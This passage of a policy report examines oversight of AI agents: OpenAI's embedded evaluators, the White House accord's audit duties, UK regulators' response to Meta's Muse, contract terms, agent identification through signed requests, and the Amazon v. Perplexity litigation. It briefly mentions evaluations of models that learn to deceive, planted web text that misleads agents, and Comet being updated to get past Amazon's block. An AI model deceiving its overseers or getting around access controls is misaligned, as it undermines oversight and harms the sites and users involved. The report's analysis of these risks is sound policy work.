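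- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the nonprofit Transluce, describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. OpenAI approves each member of Transluce's team and decides whether to grant any further access. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce can read the models' raw reasoning, including that of at least one model OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about internal-only models. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information from the public report, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete version.

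These limits are serious, but Transluce can disclose them, and will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Apollo Research has a similar right. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI can ask for confidential evidence to be removed, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish information from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report that it declined.

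Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". Critics make the same complaint about the whole programme. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees OpenAI hasn't already approved. Transluce expects broader access in early 2027, after its pilot, but it and OpenAI have not settled the details.

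Employees must also feel free to talk to evaluators. In October, OpenAI fired three people who worked on safety for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. One of the two said former colleagues were now afraid to speak, which would make an evaluator's interviews less useful.

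| Arrangement | Who picks the checker | What the checker may see | Who reads the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Employee-like access | The public |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic, which also pays | Access comparable to an employee's | Reporting standards not settled |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; approved staff | The public, after redactions |
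| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI | Records and saved versions from one large training run | The public, after redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves each team member | A few models and selected internal tests | The public, after redactions; a board committee in full |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | OpenAI | Models' inner workings during training | Mainly OpenAI's researchers; the public in part |

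In every row, the company chose its own examiner. Businesses choose their financial auditors too, but much of the trust in those audits comes from common standards, legal duties and penalties for auditors who don't meet them. Trust in embedded evaluators depends more on their reputations and on their right to say publicly what they couldn't check.

What these assessments cover may matter more to an agent's users than whether they are independent. OpenAI's first round concentrates on models during training and internal use. It could reveal whether a model has learned to deceive, which would matter in every product built on that model. But it isn't designed to show whether ChatGPT agent pauses before submitting a return, or whether HubSpot's settings stop an unwanted refund. Nobody in the table has announced plans to check either.

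### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 30 September 2026). Under its auditor clause, companies are to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator".

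The word "or" allows very different kinds of checks. An auditor usually checks whether a company follows a stated set of rules, while an evaluator may run experiments to find out what a model does. An auditor could confirm that a company completes all its planned tests even if those tests are poor. OpenAI has presented its four assessments as support for its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

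The signatories met administration officials on 3 December and agreed on deadlines. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that by 31 December each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. The companies are also to announce by then how they will introduce controls "to ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". This commitment is directly relevant to agents because the Hugging Face attack involved this kind of access. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and an independent board committee at each company should have met by then to review compliance.

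The companies choose their own auditors under this arrangement, and the December statement names only the board committee as a reader of the auditors' findings. The statement as reported sets no minimum for what auditors must be allowed to see and includes no promise of a public report. A board can act on bad news faster than the public can, since it can dismiss executives or delay a product. But its members also answer for the company's commercial success, and outsiders can't judge whether the board acted on the findings without seeing them.

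The quality of the auditors is another problem. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord has a giant loophole and asks who audits the AI auditors. She runs a firm that sells this kind of assurance, so she would benefit from stricter requirements for auditors. Her question is still a good one, because few organisations have experience testing advanced models, and most of those already work with the companies they would audit.

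### State laws on audits

Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. A company can't simply drop a legal duty when it becomes inconvenient, as it can a voluntary arrangement. Annual audits would also let readers compare one report with the next, which a six-week pilot does not allow.

The 2025 version of California's AB 1405 would have required auditors of AI systems to enrol with a state agency, which would also accept reports of misconduct. Enrolment would let customers see who is in the business and complain about bad work, but it would not show that an auditor knows how to test an agent.

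The office manager's employer might learn little more from an audit of a developer's safety procedures than from HubSpot's certificates. For an audit to help the employer decide about the printer agent, the auditor would have to examine the product as sold, with its connectors, memory and default permissions, and the employer would need to see at least a summary of the failures.

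## What users and business customers are told

People who use an agent learn about it from its advertising, sign-up screens, settings and terms and conditions, and few will read an audit or a system card. A company that buys an agent also has a contract, which can require the supplier to tell it much more.

### Before lending an agent an account

Anyone about to connect an email account or a payment card to an agent needs answers to five questions:

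- What can it do without asking? A promise to ask before "important" actions could cover only payments, or it could also cover sending back a printer.
- What data does it take and keep? The answer should cover how long the supplier stores the data, whether it trains models on it, and what happens to messages from people who have never heard of the agent.
- How often does it fail? If an agent gets one order in 200 wrong, an office manager who places two orders a month can expect a mistake about once in eight years. A company that places 100 orders a day can expect one every two days.
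- Does anyone pay to influence its choices? A shop might pay the supplier for each sale, for example.
- Who makes good a loss? If the agent orders the wrong printer, the shop, the card company or the supplier might refund the money, or the user might have to bear the cost.

UK consumer law already requires suppliers to answer some of these questions. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces rules that product information must be clear and must not mislead or leave out key facts. In a statement of 24 November, the CMA (2026) explained how these rules apply to personal agents. Suppliers should tell people about the agent's risks and limitations at sign-up. During use, people need enough information to understand what could happen if they give the agent more access or autonomy. The CMA's reason is that suppliers "will always have far more information than their customers do" about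 how such a product works. The CMA did not say whether suppliers must publish a failure rate, so a supplier could argue that a general warning about mistakes is enough.

### Meta's Muse in the UK

The CMA issued that statement on the day Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in the UK. Muse can shop, book travel and send emails. Meta had signed agreements with companies including Sainsbury's, Marks & Spencer and easyJet, according to LBC's *Regulators issue warnings after UK brands sign up to Meta’s AI assistant*.

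Regulators had spent months preparing for such products. In March, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published guidance for businesses that use agents to answer queries or process refunds (Digital Policy Alert, *Competition and Markets Authority published guidance on complying with consumer law*). On 30 October, the CMA and the three other members of the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) issued *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a statement on how existing law applies to personal agents. The other members are the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the communications regulator Ofcom and the data protection authority, the Information Commission (ICO).

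The four regulators sent a joint letter on 16 November to the Chancellor, two other secretaries of state and the Minister for AI, according to the DRCF (2026). According to the summary of the letter in Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026), they expect firms to contact them early, meet the legal requirements before launch and check later product changes against those requirements. They also complained about some firms' behaviour, writing that "engagement has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators" (quoted in Loosemore, *Latest Agentic Score*, 2026).

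Muse launched eight days later, and three of the four regulators issued statements that day. The CMA announced that, after several weeks of talks, Meta had amended its consumer terms to make them fairer. It did not say which clauses had changed, so users can't tell from the announcement what protection they gained. The CMA is still talking to Meta and plans to review how Muse works in practice.

The ICO said Meta had agreed to voluntary monitoring and reporting as the product develops. Paul Arnold, the ICO's chief executive, told the press that this would let his staff scrutinise the technology. LBC does not say what Meta will report or how often. The reports will go to the regulator, so they will help users only if the ICO acts on them or publishes what it learns.

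The FCA told technology firms to assess whether their agents provide regulated services such as financial promotions, advice or payments, according to The News International's *Meta’s Muse launch in Britain puts AI agents under UK regulatory spotlight* (2026). Legal 500 explains that whether the rules apply depends on what the agent does, so a firm cannot escape them by calling itself a technology provider. If an assistant that explains household spending starts recommending credit products, its supplier might need authorisation as a credit broker. The FCA's chief executive told MPs in October that tools that give only general information fall outside financial regulation. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that he was not yet asking for new powers over AI.

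Regulators persuaded Meta to change its terms and agree to the reporting arrangement, without ordering it to do either. But the talks were based on legal duties that apply whether or not Meta cooperates. It must not mislead consumers, its terms must be fair, it must protect personal data, and it needs authorisation for any regulated financial service.

The CMA could also credibly threaten companies with penalties. It can fine a company up to 10% of its global turnover and order it to compensate customers, according to the law firm BCLP's commentary, *CMA Uses New Consumer Powers To Fine Firms £6 Million* (2026). Cochrane (2026) writes in *Direct consumer enforcement* that the CMA has opened 20 investigations under these powers and imposed more than £11.8 million in fines since April 2026. The three cases it closed in October concerned pre-ticked boxes, an unclear joining fee and false time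 limits on offers. Those are simpler matters than whether an agent's settings screen misleads people.

The CMA's talks with Meta were probably quicker than enforcement would have been. The CMA opened eight pricing investigations in November 2025 and had settled seven by mid-October 2026. But a formal case can end in a published decision that other suppliers can study. The talks improved only Meta's terms, and other suppliers can't tell from the CMA's statement which clauses to avoid.

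### What Muse's users can find out

The Paypers' *Meta brings Muse AI agent to the UK with retail partners* and Punto Informatico's *Meta Muse arriva nel Regno Unito, ma le autorità vigilano* report Meta's claims about the product. Those claims answer some of the five questions much better than others.

| Question | What Meta or the CMA has said | What a user might still ask |
|---|---|---|
| Acting without asking | Muse needs approval to buy something or send an email. A separate "security agent" checks its actions against the user's permissions. | Can it submit a form or cancel a booking unasked? |
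| Data | Users choose which apps to connect and whether Meta may train models on their interactions. Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods. | How long does Meta keep the emails and pages that Muse reads? |
| Failures | Meta tests the product internally so that it can add protections before release. | How often does Muse get a purchase or a message wrong? |
| Paid influence | Meta does not share conversations with advertisers or with its own advertising systems. | Do partner shops pay, and does that affect what Muse recommends? |
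| Losses | Meta has made its terms fairer. | Will Meta refund a mistaken purchase? |

Meta's full terms may include answers to some of the questions in the last column, but users would be better off with a plain sentence at sign-up than with a clause they have to search for.

Users and business customers have reason to ask about failures. Some of Meta's own staff were worried about Muse, according to a Reuters story that appeared less than a week before Muse reached the UK and that The Paypers cites. Muse sent one of them a message containing random bank balances, and reminded another to answer a relative's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Most of the problems reportedly came from a bug that Meta has since fixed. A few anecdotes aren't enough to estimate how often an app with millions of downloads fails.

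The ICO's guidance on agents and personal data is due in spring 2027, when people will already have used Muse for months. Its call for evidence closed in the week before the launch. *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* (Malcolm, 2026) describes two of the difficulties for the ICO. An agent's access to data can change as it works, which creates security risks, and people can't give meaningful permission if nobody has told them about the risks of the actions they authorise. Data protection law already applies, but until the guidance is published, suppliers have to work out for themselves what the law requires of an agent.

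Until then, the ICO and the CMA advise people to start with the most limited mode, connect few accounts, find out how to delete what the agent remembers, and check their settings regularly. This is good advice, but it leaves a lot of the work to the user.

### Paid influence on an agent's choices

Shops have long paid for prominent places in search results and on comparison sites. A shopper can scroll past these listings, but one who asks an agent to choose may see only the product it chose.

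PYMNTS's *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can’t Connect Visits to Sales* reports that eight in ten merchants expect to pay commissions on sales made through agents. Charging by the sale may be difficult, however, because none of the merchants in the study could fully connect visits from AI products to completed purchases.

von Thun (2026), in *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger*, warns that the largest suppliers could charge unreasonable commissions and manipulate consumers. He directs the European arm of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies. In his view, an agent that knows its user's preferences and connects to their bank, calendar and email is much harder to leave than a chatbot. If he is right, users may stay with an agent even after they learn that it steers them.

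Suppose the office manager's agent finds two suitable printers, one for $250 whose seller pays no commission and one for $280 whose seller pays 8%. If the agent picks the second, the agent's supplier earns $22.40 and she pays $30 more than she needed to. A statement in the terms that the supplier "may receive commissions" would not help her notice this. She would need to be told, when the agent proposes the printer, that the seller is paying the supplier and that a cheaper printer met her requirements.

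According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026), the DRCF asked businesses in its October statement to consider how they will disclose commercial interests that influence an agent's recommendations. That is a mild request, but the ban on leaving out key information may already require disclosure, since a payment that changes which product someone buys is hard to describe as a minor detail.

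Suppliers have a reason not to tell users when brands pay for recommendations. The Paypers' *Zeta survey on AI holiday shopping* reports that, of 2,000 US adults who use AI for shopping, 58% would trust a recommendation less if they learned that a brand had paid for it. A supplier that discloses these payments may therefore lose customers to one that hides them, unless the law requires both to disclose.

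von Thun would also have governments oblige suppliers to act in the user's interest. Disclosure allows a supplier to steer people as long as it admits doing so, whereas his proposal could forbid the steering itself. The difficulty is deciding what the user's interest is, because one person wants the cheapest printer and another wants the most reliable. But a supplier that ranked products by commission would serve neither of them.

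### What consumers trust agents to do

In June, the DRCF regulators' *Call for Input* (2026) asked the public, companies and academics which risks people feel exposed to, and how much risk they would accept for the benefits of AI. The resulting report, *Consumer Interest and AI*, cites a survey in which 66% of consumers trusted AI to compare prices but only 11% trusted it to place an order for them. In another survey, 60% said they would stop using a shopping agent after one mistake. These figures come from Lewis Silkin's summary, which does not name the surveys or their participants.

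Others have asked similar questions, including the payments company GoCardless, which commissioned a YouGov survey and published the results in GoCardless' *Black Friday*.

| Survey | Who answered | Research and comparison | Ordering and paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited by the DRCF, in Lewis Silkin | "Consumers" | 66% trust AI to compare prices | 11% trust it to place an order |
| GoCardless | UK adults | 24% had used AI to research a product in the past three months | 13% are likely to let AI make a payment in the next year |
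| PYMNTS | "Consumers" | More than half would let an agent search and compare | 6% would let it buy on its own |
| Zeta, in The Paypers | US adults who shop with AI | 88% use AI to compare products, prices or reviews | 9% would let it buy gifts without review; 50% would if they approved each one |

The surveys used different questions and groups, but the share of people willing to let an agent buy is low in all of them. Zeta's figures suggest that much of the reluctance is about losing control, since willingness rises from 9% to 50% if the shopper approves each purchase. Meta says Muse works this way, so the 11% may understate how many people would use an agent like Muse. The FCA also found, in research on financial services, that people became less willing to use AI as it became more autonomous. Even so, 13% of consumers would give AI real-time access to their banking data.

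These are mostly answers to hypothetical questions, and GoCardless sells a checkout for agents. Its survey is more useful on who should pay for mistakes. If an AI assistant paid the wrong amount or the wrong business, 44% thought the company that provides it should put this right, and 22% thought the payer should, because they had given permission. A supplier's terms may assign responsibility differently. The CMA warns that terms should not surprise users about who is responsible, and a clause that left every loss with the user would surprise many respondents.

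### Contract terms for business customers

Consumer law protects people who buy for themselves, but a company that uses an agent depends mostly on its contract for protection. Legal 500 gives the example of a retailer that is happy for an agent to check order status but wants to assess separately any feature that starts returns or requests refunds.

Suppose an update lets this agent issue refunds by itself. Before the update, the worst it could do was give a shopper wrong information, as Air Canada's chatbot did. If it now handles 500 refund requests a day and wrongly approves 1% of them, at an average of £40, the retailer loses £200 a day, or £6,000 in a month if nobody notices. A contract that gives the supplier a general right to update its service may let it turn on refunds without asking the retailer.

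A change-control clause prevents this by listing the changes that require advance notice, testing or the customer's approval. Legal 500 suggests basing the list on what the agent can do. The list could include access to a new kind of data, a link to another company's service, or the removal of a confirmation step. With thirty days' notice, the retailer could test the refund feature on old cases and set a limit of £50 per refund. The clause should also cover replacing the underlying model.

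A clause on records gives the retailer access to logs of what the shopper asked for, what the agent did and which controls were on at the time. If a log contains only "refund issued", the retailer can't tell whether the shopper lied, the agent misread the refund policy or someone planted an instruction. The retailer will also need the logs after the contract ends, because disputes can arise months later.

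Logs cover only the retailer's own runs. An audit right lets the retailer, or a specialist it hires, inspect the supplier's tests and controls, including how often the refund feature failed before release. A supplier with thousands of customers is unlikely to let each of them carry out an audit, but it could commission one independent audit and share the report with them all. If another company developed the model, the audit may also cover only the agent developer. To have the model developer audited too, the retailer needs the agent developer to obtain a matching right from that company.

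The contract should also say who pays for mistakes. If the supplier switched on refunds without the retailer's approval, the supplier should bear the £6,000 loss. If the retailer approved the feature and set the limit too high, it is fairer for the retailer to bear it. A cap on liability can shift most of the loss back to the retailer. If the cap were one month's fees, say £500, the retailer would bear the other £5,500 even if the supplier was at fault. A supplier that refuses to cover mistaken refunds may not trust the feature much.

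Legal 500 also advises the parties to agree on who can suspend a single feature and what happens to actions in progress. The retailer could then stop refunds while the agent kept answering questions about deliveries, which isn't possible on platforms that can only stop every agent at once.

These terms don't change what the retailer owes its customers. According to Lewis Silkin's summary of the regulators' position, a business remains responsible for its agent's decisions. If the agent refuses a shopper a refund they are legally entitled to, the retailer has to pay the shopper and then try to recover its costs from the supplier.

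### Unread notices and weak bargaining positions

All this assumes that people read what suppliers tell them and that customers can negotiate. Users of Claude Code approve nearly all of its permission requests, which are single questions about work in front of them, so they are unlikely to study twenty pages of terms more carefully. A shop with five employees can ask for notice of new features, but the supplier can refuse.

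Safe defaults protect people who don't read the information they're given. An agent could start in its most limited mode, with the user turning on access to payments and private messages separately. The ICO expects suppliers to build in privacy "by design and default", and consumer law already applies the same idea to paid extras. The CMA fined the retailer Appliances Direct £1.2 million and ordered it to refund about £432,000, partly because it had automatically signed customers up for additional services. That rule concerns charges, so it doesn't directly cover an agent that starts with wide permissions. Safe defaults also don't protect users who switch them off to save time, as many programmers do.

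Small companies can gain bargaining power through standard terms. A trade association or an insurer could draft a model contract with a change-control clause and a right to logs, and ask suppliers to accept it for all its members. A dispute over other Meta terms suggests that collective pressure can work. Meta planned to require businesses on its platforms to let it collect content from their websites, which it could use in its AI features. Industry groups complained, and on 28 October Meta paused the change to consult them, according to Society for Computers & Law's *CMA investigates Meta's commercial terms*. Two days later the CMA (2026) opened a competition investigation, and it has not decided whether Meta broke the law. The regulator's involvement may have done more than the complaints to bring about the pause.

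The strongest protection is a duty that customers cannot sign away. In the UK, an unfair term does not bind a consumer, even one who clicked "accept", so a supplier gains little from hiding such a term in a long document. These duties may lead suppliers to raise prices or launch later in the UK, and they achieve little if nobody enforces them. A five-person shop gets much less from them because the law usually does not treat it as a consumer. Lawmakers could close part of that gap by requiring suppliers to give every business customer advance notice of new capabilities and a way to keep them switched off.

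## Whether an agent must identify itself to the sites and people it deals with

Contracts and consumer law mostly protect people who chose an agent, which leaves out the shop that took back the office manager's printer. Her agent could tell the shop three separate things: that it is software, which company supplies it, and on whose authority it acts.

A shop that knows a visitor is software can take extra care with a refund. If it also knows the supplier's name, it knows whom to contact when fifty false returns arrive in an hour. Proof that the customer authorized the agent matters if she later denies having ordered anything. An agent can reveal one of these facts without the others. For example, its login shows whose account it is using, but not that it is software or that the customer approved this particular return.

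### How a website can recognise an agent

When a browser asks a site for a page, it sends a user-agent string, a line of text that names the software. A supplier can put its agent's name there, and the site can check the name against its rules. Many sites publish such rules in robots.txt, a file that lists which software may fetch which pages. But any program can send the same string as Google's Chrome browser, and robots.txt can't stop software that ignores it.

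A supplier can also publish the internet addresses of its machines. An impostor can't easily use one of these addresses, because the site's replies would go to the supplier. This works when the agent's browser runs on the supplier's servers, but not when the agent works in the user's own browser, because it then connects from her home or office and no published list could cover all of those addresses.

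Signed requests are the hardest to fake. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, published a format for them in 2024 as RFC 9421. If the printer shop checked such signatures, the process would look roughly like this:

1. The supplier creates a pair of linked keys, which are long numbers. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key on its website.
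2. The agent's browser prepares a request for the returns page. The supplier's software writes a short text containing the shop's domain name, the time, an expiry time and a random number.
3. The software uses the private key to compute a signature from this text. It attaches the signature to the request, with a note of which key it used and where to find the public one.
4. The shop checks that the key belongs to a supplier it recognises, and fetches the public key or uses a saved copy.
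5. The shop rebuilds the text from the request it received and tests the signature with the public key. Only someone with the private key could have made a signature that passes.
6. The shop rejects the request if it has expired or if the random number has appeared before, so nobody can copy the request and send it again.

A thief who sends the copied signature to another shop also fails, because that shop's domain name doesn't match. But a valid signature doesn't show that the office manager approved the return, or that the agent understood her.

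Signing is harder for an agent that runs in the user's browser, because a single private key copied onto millions of computers would not stay secret. The supplier could instead sign each request on its own servers, or give each copy of the browser a separate key that soon expires.

RFC 9421 is a general format and does not specify which details a bot should sign or where its owner should publish the keys. In 2025 the IETF set up a working group, Web Bot Auth, to settle such questions for bots and agents. In October of that year, the card company Visa announced its Trusted Agent Protocol, which uses the same kind of signature to help merchants tell shopping agents from malicious bots.

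### How many agents identify themselves

Few products used any of these methods at the end of 2025. Staufer and colleagues found that 7 of the 30 agents in their index published stable user-agent strings and IP address ranges, and that only ChatGPT agent signed its requests. Six agents used strings like Chrome's and home or local addresses, so a website would take them for ordinary visitors. At least 17 agents were in neither the group of seven nor the group of six.

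For 21 of the 30 products, the researchers found no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that they were dealing with AI. Business platforms generally left disclosure to their customers. Sixteen products had no clear public statement about how they treat robots.txt, reach websites, or handle CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that sites use to keep bots out. One developer, Browser Use, advertised that its agent could get past anti-bot systems and browse "like a human".

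Perplexity defends ignoring robots.txt by saying that AI assistants "work just like a human assistant" when they fetch pages for someone. The comparison has some force, because an agent, unlike a crawler, which copies pages for its owner's purposes, opens pages that its user could have opened herself. But a human assistant would not normally pretend to be the person they work for, for example when taking the printer back to the shop for the office manager.

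### Amazon's dispute with Perplexity

Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not authorised to use the Amazon store. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the agent. In Amazon's account of the following months, quoted by the marketing news site PPC Land, Amazon explained that it required all AI agents to "act transparently", and on 19 August 2025 it put up a technical barrier against Comet. Amazon alleges that Perplexity released an update within 24 hours that got around the barrier.

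On 31 October, Amazon (2025) wrote to Perplexity's chief executive, complaining of a "refusal to operate transparently" and objecting that Comet might not choose the best price or delivery method. Amazon sued a few days later. Perplexity answered that users had the right to choose their own assistants and that Amazon was protecting its advertising business, as Sriram and Nair (2025) reported in *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool*.

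Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. To win under the CFAA, Amazon had to prove that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year.

An earlier case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), supports Amazon's position. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled on a company whose users had given it their Facebook logins. According to Jones Day (2026), another law firm, the court held that Facebook could still withdraw the company's access, and that the company broke the law by continuing after a written demand to stop. On this reading, a user's permission is not enough once the site has refused.

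On 9 March 2026, the trial judge, Maxine Chesney, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. She thought the question was close but found that Amazon would probably succeed because it had not authorised Perplexity, even if its customers had. The appeals court suspended the order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

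### Why the appeals court sided with Perplexity

On 4 August, three judges of the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction. They based their reasoning more on who had entered Amazon's computers than on whether Amazon had given permission.

According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, the CFAA applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the Ninth Circuit took access to mean "entering a computer system itself". A company that only receives information about a site therefore hasn't accessed it. In the earlier *Power Ventures* case, the court concentrated on authorisation and assumed, without much analysis, that the company had gained access.

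**Perplexity's servers did not contact Amazon's directly.** Wilson Sonsini (2026), also a law firm, reports that, as the court described it, only the user's browser contacts Amazon, while Perplexity's servers exchange screenshots and instructions with the assistant on the user's computer. According to Perplexity's brief, as reported by PPC Land, Amazon's own expert had conceded that there were "no direct requests from Perplexity hosts to Amazon.com". In *Power Ventures*, by contrast, the company's systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook without passing through a user's computer.

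Judge Milan Smith wrote that the assistant, however advanced, was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The court therefore concluded that the user accessed Amazon's store with the tool's help.

This is the weakest step, because two parties can control a tool. The user asks for a printer under $300, but Perplexity's servers choose which pages to open and what to click. Perplexity compared the assistant to a browser's autofill feature, according to Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest*, but autofill only enters details the user has saved. At the hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested instead that "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. A Reuters story carried by Stockopedia quotes him as saying that much of the case depended on finding the right analogy.

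The judges reached the same result under both laws, but the difficulty is greater under the Californian one. There the court asked who was "accessing or causing the access", and a company that sends every instruction to click looks very much as if it is causing the access.

**Courts resolve doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favour**, a principle called lenity. It applied here because the CFAA creates crimes as well as grounds for a lawsuit. The judges feared that if Comet's visits were illegal, people who used it to shop could be guilty of a crime too. This is the decision's best argument, because it holds even if the tool argument leaves some doubt. Congress passed the law to punish hackers, and few people would expect it to cover a customer who logs in to her own account to buy a printer.

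The court also thought Amazon's evidence of harm was weak. It found the company's cybersecurity concerns unconvincing and the risk of a poor product choice too abstract. Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

Kieran McCarthy, who had called the injunction "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the CFAA, approved of the result in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026). In comments on the same page, the law professor Eric Goldman was less comfortable. He noted that a supplier that does more to help its users could at some point become the one who accesses the site, and that nobody knows where that point is.

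The judges decided only that Amazon probably couldn't use these two hacking laws against an agent that worked this way. They were assessing Amazon's chances on an early record, and did not address claims based on contracts or on other kinds of wrongdoing. They also did not decide whether Comet should identify itself. In a footnote, they confirmed that Amazon could still regulate its own users through its terms of service.

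### The same question for an agent on the supplier's servers

The office manager's agent used a browser on the supplier's servers. Suppose the shop had written to the supplier demanding that the agent stay away, and the agent had then come back to return the printer.

| Step in the court's reasoning | Comet in the user's browser | Agent on the supplier's servers |
|---|---|---|
| Access means entering the computer | Applies | Applies |
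| Which machine contacts the shop | The user's | The supplier's |
| Which person is behind the tool | The user, according to the court | The user, the supplier or both |
| Lenity | Favours Perplexity | Still helps the supplier, but leaves less doubt to resolve |

The shop would have a much stronger claim, because the supplier's own machine would send requests to the shop's computers after a refusal. That resembles *Power Ventures*, which the judges distinguished but did not overrule. The supplier could answer that the office manager typed her own password and ordered the return. Goldman mentions a copyright case in which customers of a remote recording service, rather than the service, counted as making the copies because they pressed the button. A court might apply that reasoning to her request, so the shop would not be certain to win.

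Wilson Sonsini advises agent developers to avoid connecting their own systems directly to other companies' sites. Miller (2026), in *Amazon loss in US Perplexity AI case could rewrite rules*, likewise sees a strong incentive to build agents that work through users' devices. The ruling therefore legally protects this design, which is the one shops are least able to recognise.

### Amazon turns to its terms of service

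Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider the ruling, but on 10 September the court left it in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Ten days later, shoppers who sent Meta's Muse to Amazon saw a notice that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent" broke the conditions they had accepted. Meta had declined a request to remove Amazon from Muse, Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*.

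Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself, that Meta had never said Muse would visit the store, and that Muse appeared to keep customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse couldn't see passwords. Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* reports that Meta had also said Muse's browsing "will appear as your activity". Meta's published list of crawlers has no user-agent string for Muse, so Amazon had no name to put in robots.txt.

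Amazon's conditions bind its shoppers but not Meta, so enforcing them in court could mean suing its own customers, which few shops would want to do. Blocking an agent by technical means is easier. The Muse block shows that a site with Amazon's resources can sometimes recognise an agent that doesn't identify itself, though a small shop probably couldn't.

On 21 September, Amazon also filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court about what Perplexity's servers did. A judge dismissed parts of it but let the claims about iPhones and iPads proceed, as Eslinger (2026) reported on 1 December in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*. If Amazon can show that Perplexity's servers contacted Amazon's store in some versions of the product, the August reasoning would not protect those versions.

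### The case for identification

Shops watch for signs of fraud, such as a login from an unfamiliar address followed by an expensive order. An honest agent running on a supplier's server can produce the same signs. If the agent identified itself with a signature, the shop could check it and let the order through, instead of freezing the customer's account or, worse, learning to ignore the warning signs.

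Identification also helps when an agent gives false information by mistake. Suppose an update makes one supplier's agent choose "faulty" as the reason for every return. A shop that can see which returns came from that agent can pause them and call the supplier. Without identification, the shop sees only a hundred apparently unconnected customers returning printers as faulty. A shop that knows an agent placed a large order might also sensibly ask the customer to confirm it, since text planted on a web page could have misled the agent.

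Sites also have rules that depend on who is visiting. A ticket seller may allow four tickets per person, but one person could get around that limit by running a hundred agents. Amazon compares shopping agents to food-delivery apps, which it says should "operate openly" and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

### The case for letting users choose their tools

People use password managers, screen readers and ad blockers without asking each website's permission. For someone who can't easily use a mouse, an agent can be as important as a screen reader. If the office manager may return a printer by filling in a form, it's hard to see why the shop should decide which software they use to fill it in.

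Identification can let a large shop turn away rival agents and reserve its customers for its own. Amazon demanded that agents identify themselves but also claimed the right to refuse them, so an agent that complied could expect to be refused. Search Engine Journal found that on 22 September Amazon's robots.txt disallowed 99 named agents from the entire site, including one called GoogleAgent-Shopping. Amazon has its own AI shopping tools, Rufus and Buy for Me.

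Some of Amazon's objections support this suspicion. It complains that agents bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages. Those parts may help some customers, but they also help Amazon decide what people see, and a customer who just wants to compare prices has a legitimate reason to avoid them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that supported Perplexity in court, argues that big companies too often use the CFAA to bully newcomers that build tools for users.

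Both sides have a good case because they are mostly arguing about different questions. The security arguments support a duty to identify the agent, and the competition arguments support a limit on the site's right to turn it away. Lawmakers could adopt both, so that agents would have to identify themselves when they place an order, return goods or send a message, and a dominant site could refuse them for fraud, excessive traffic or breaking purchase limits, but not for belonging to a competitor. The site would have to apply the same rules to its own agents. Somebody would still have to judge whether a security reason was genuine. Until the law stops dominant sites from refusing agents because they belong to a competitor, suppliers will have little reason to identify their agents voluntarily.

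### Identifying the agent without naming the user

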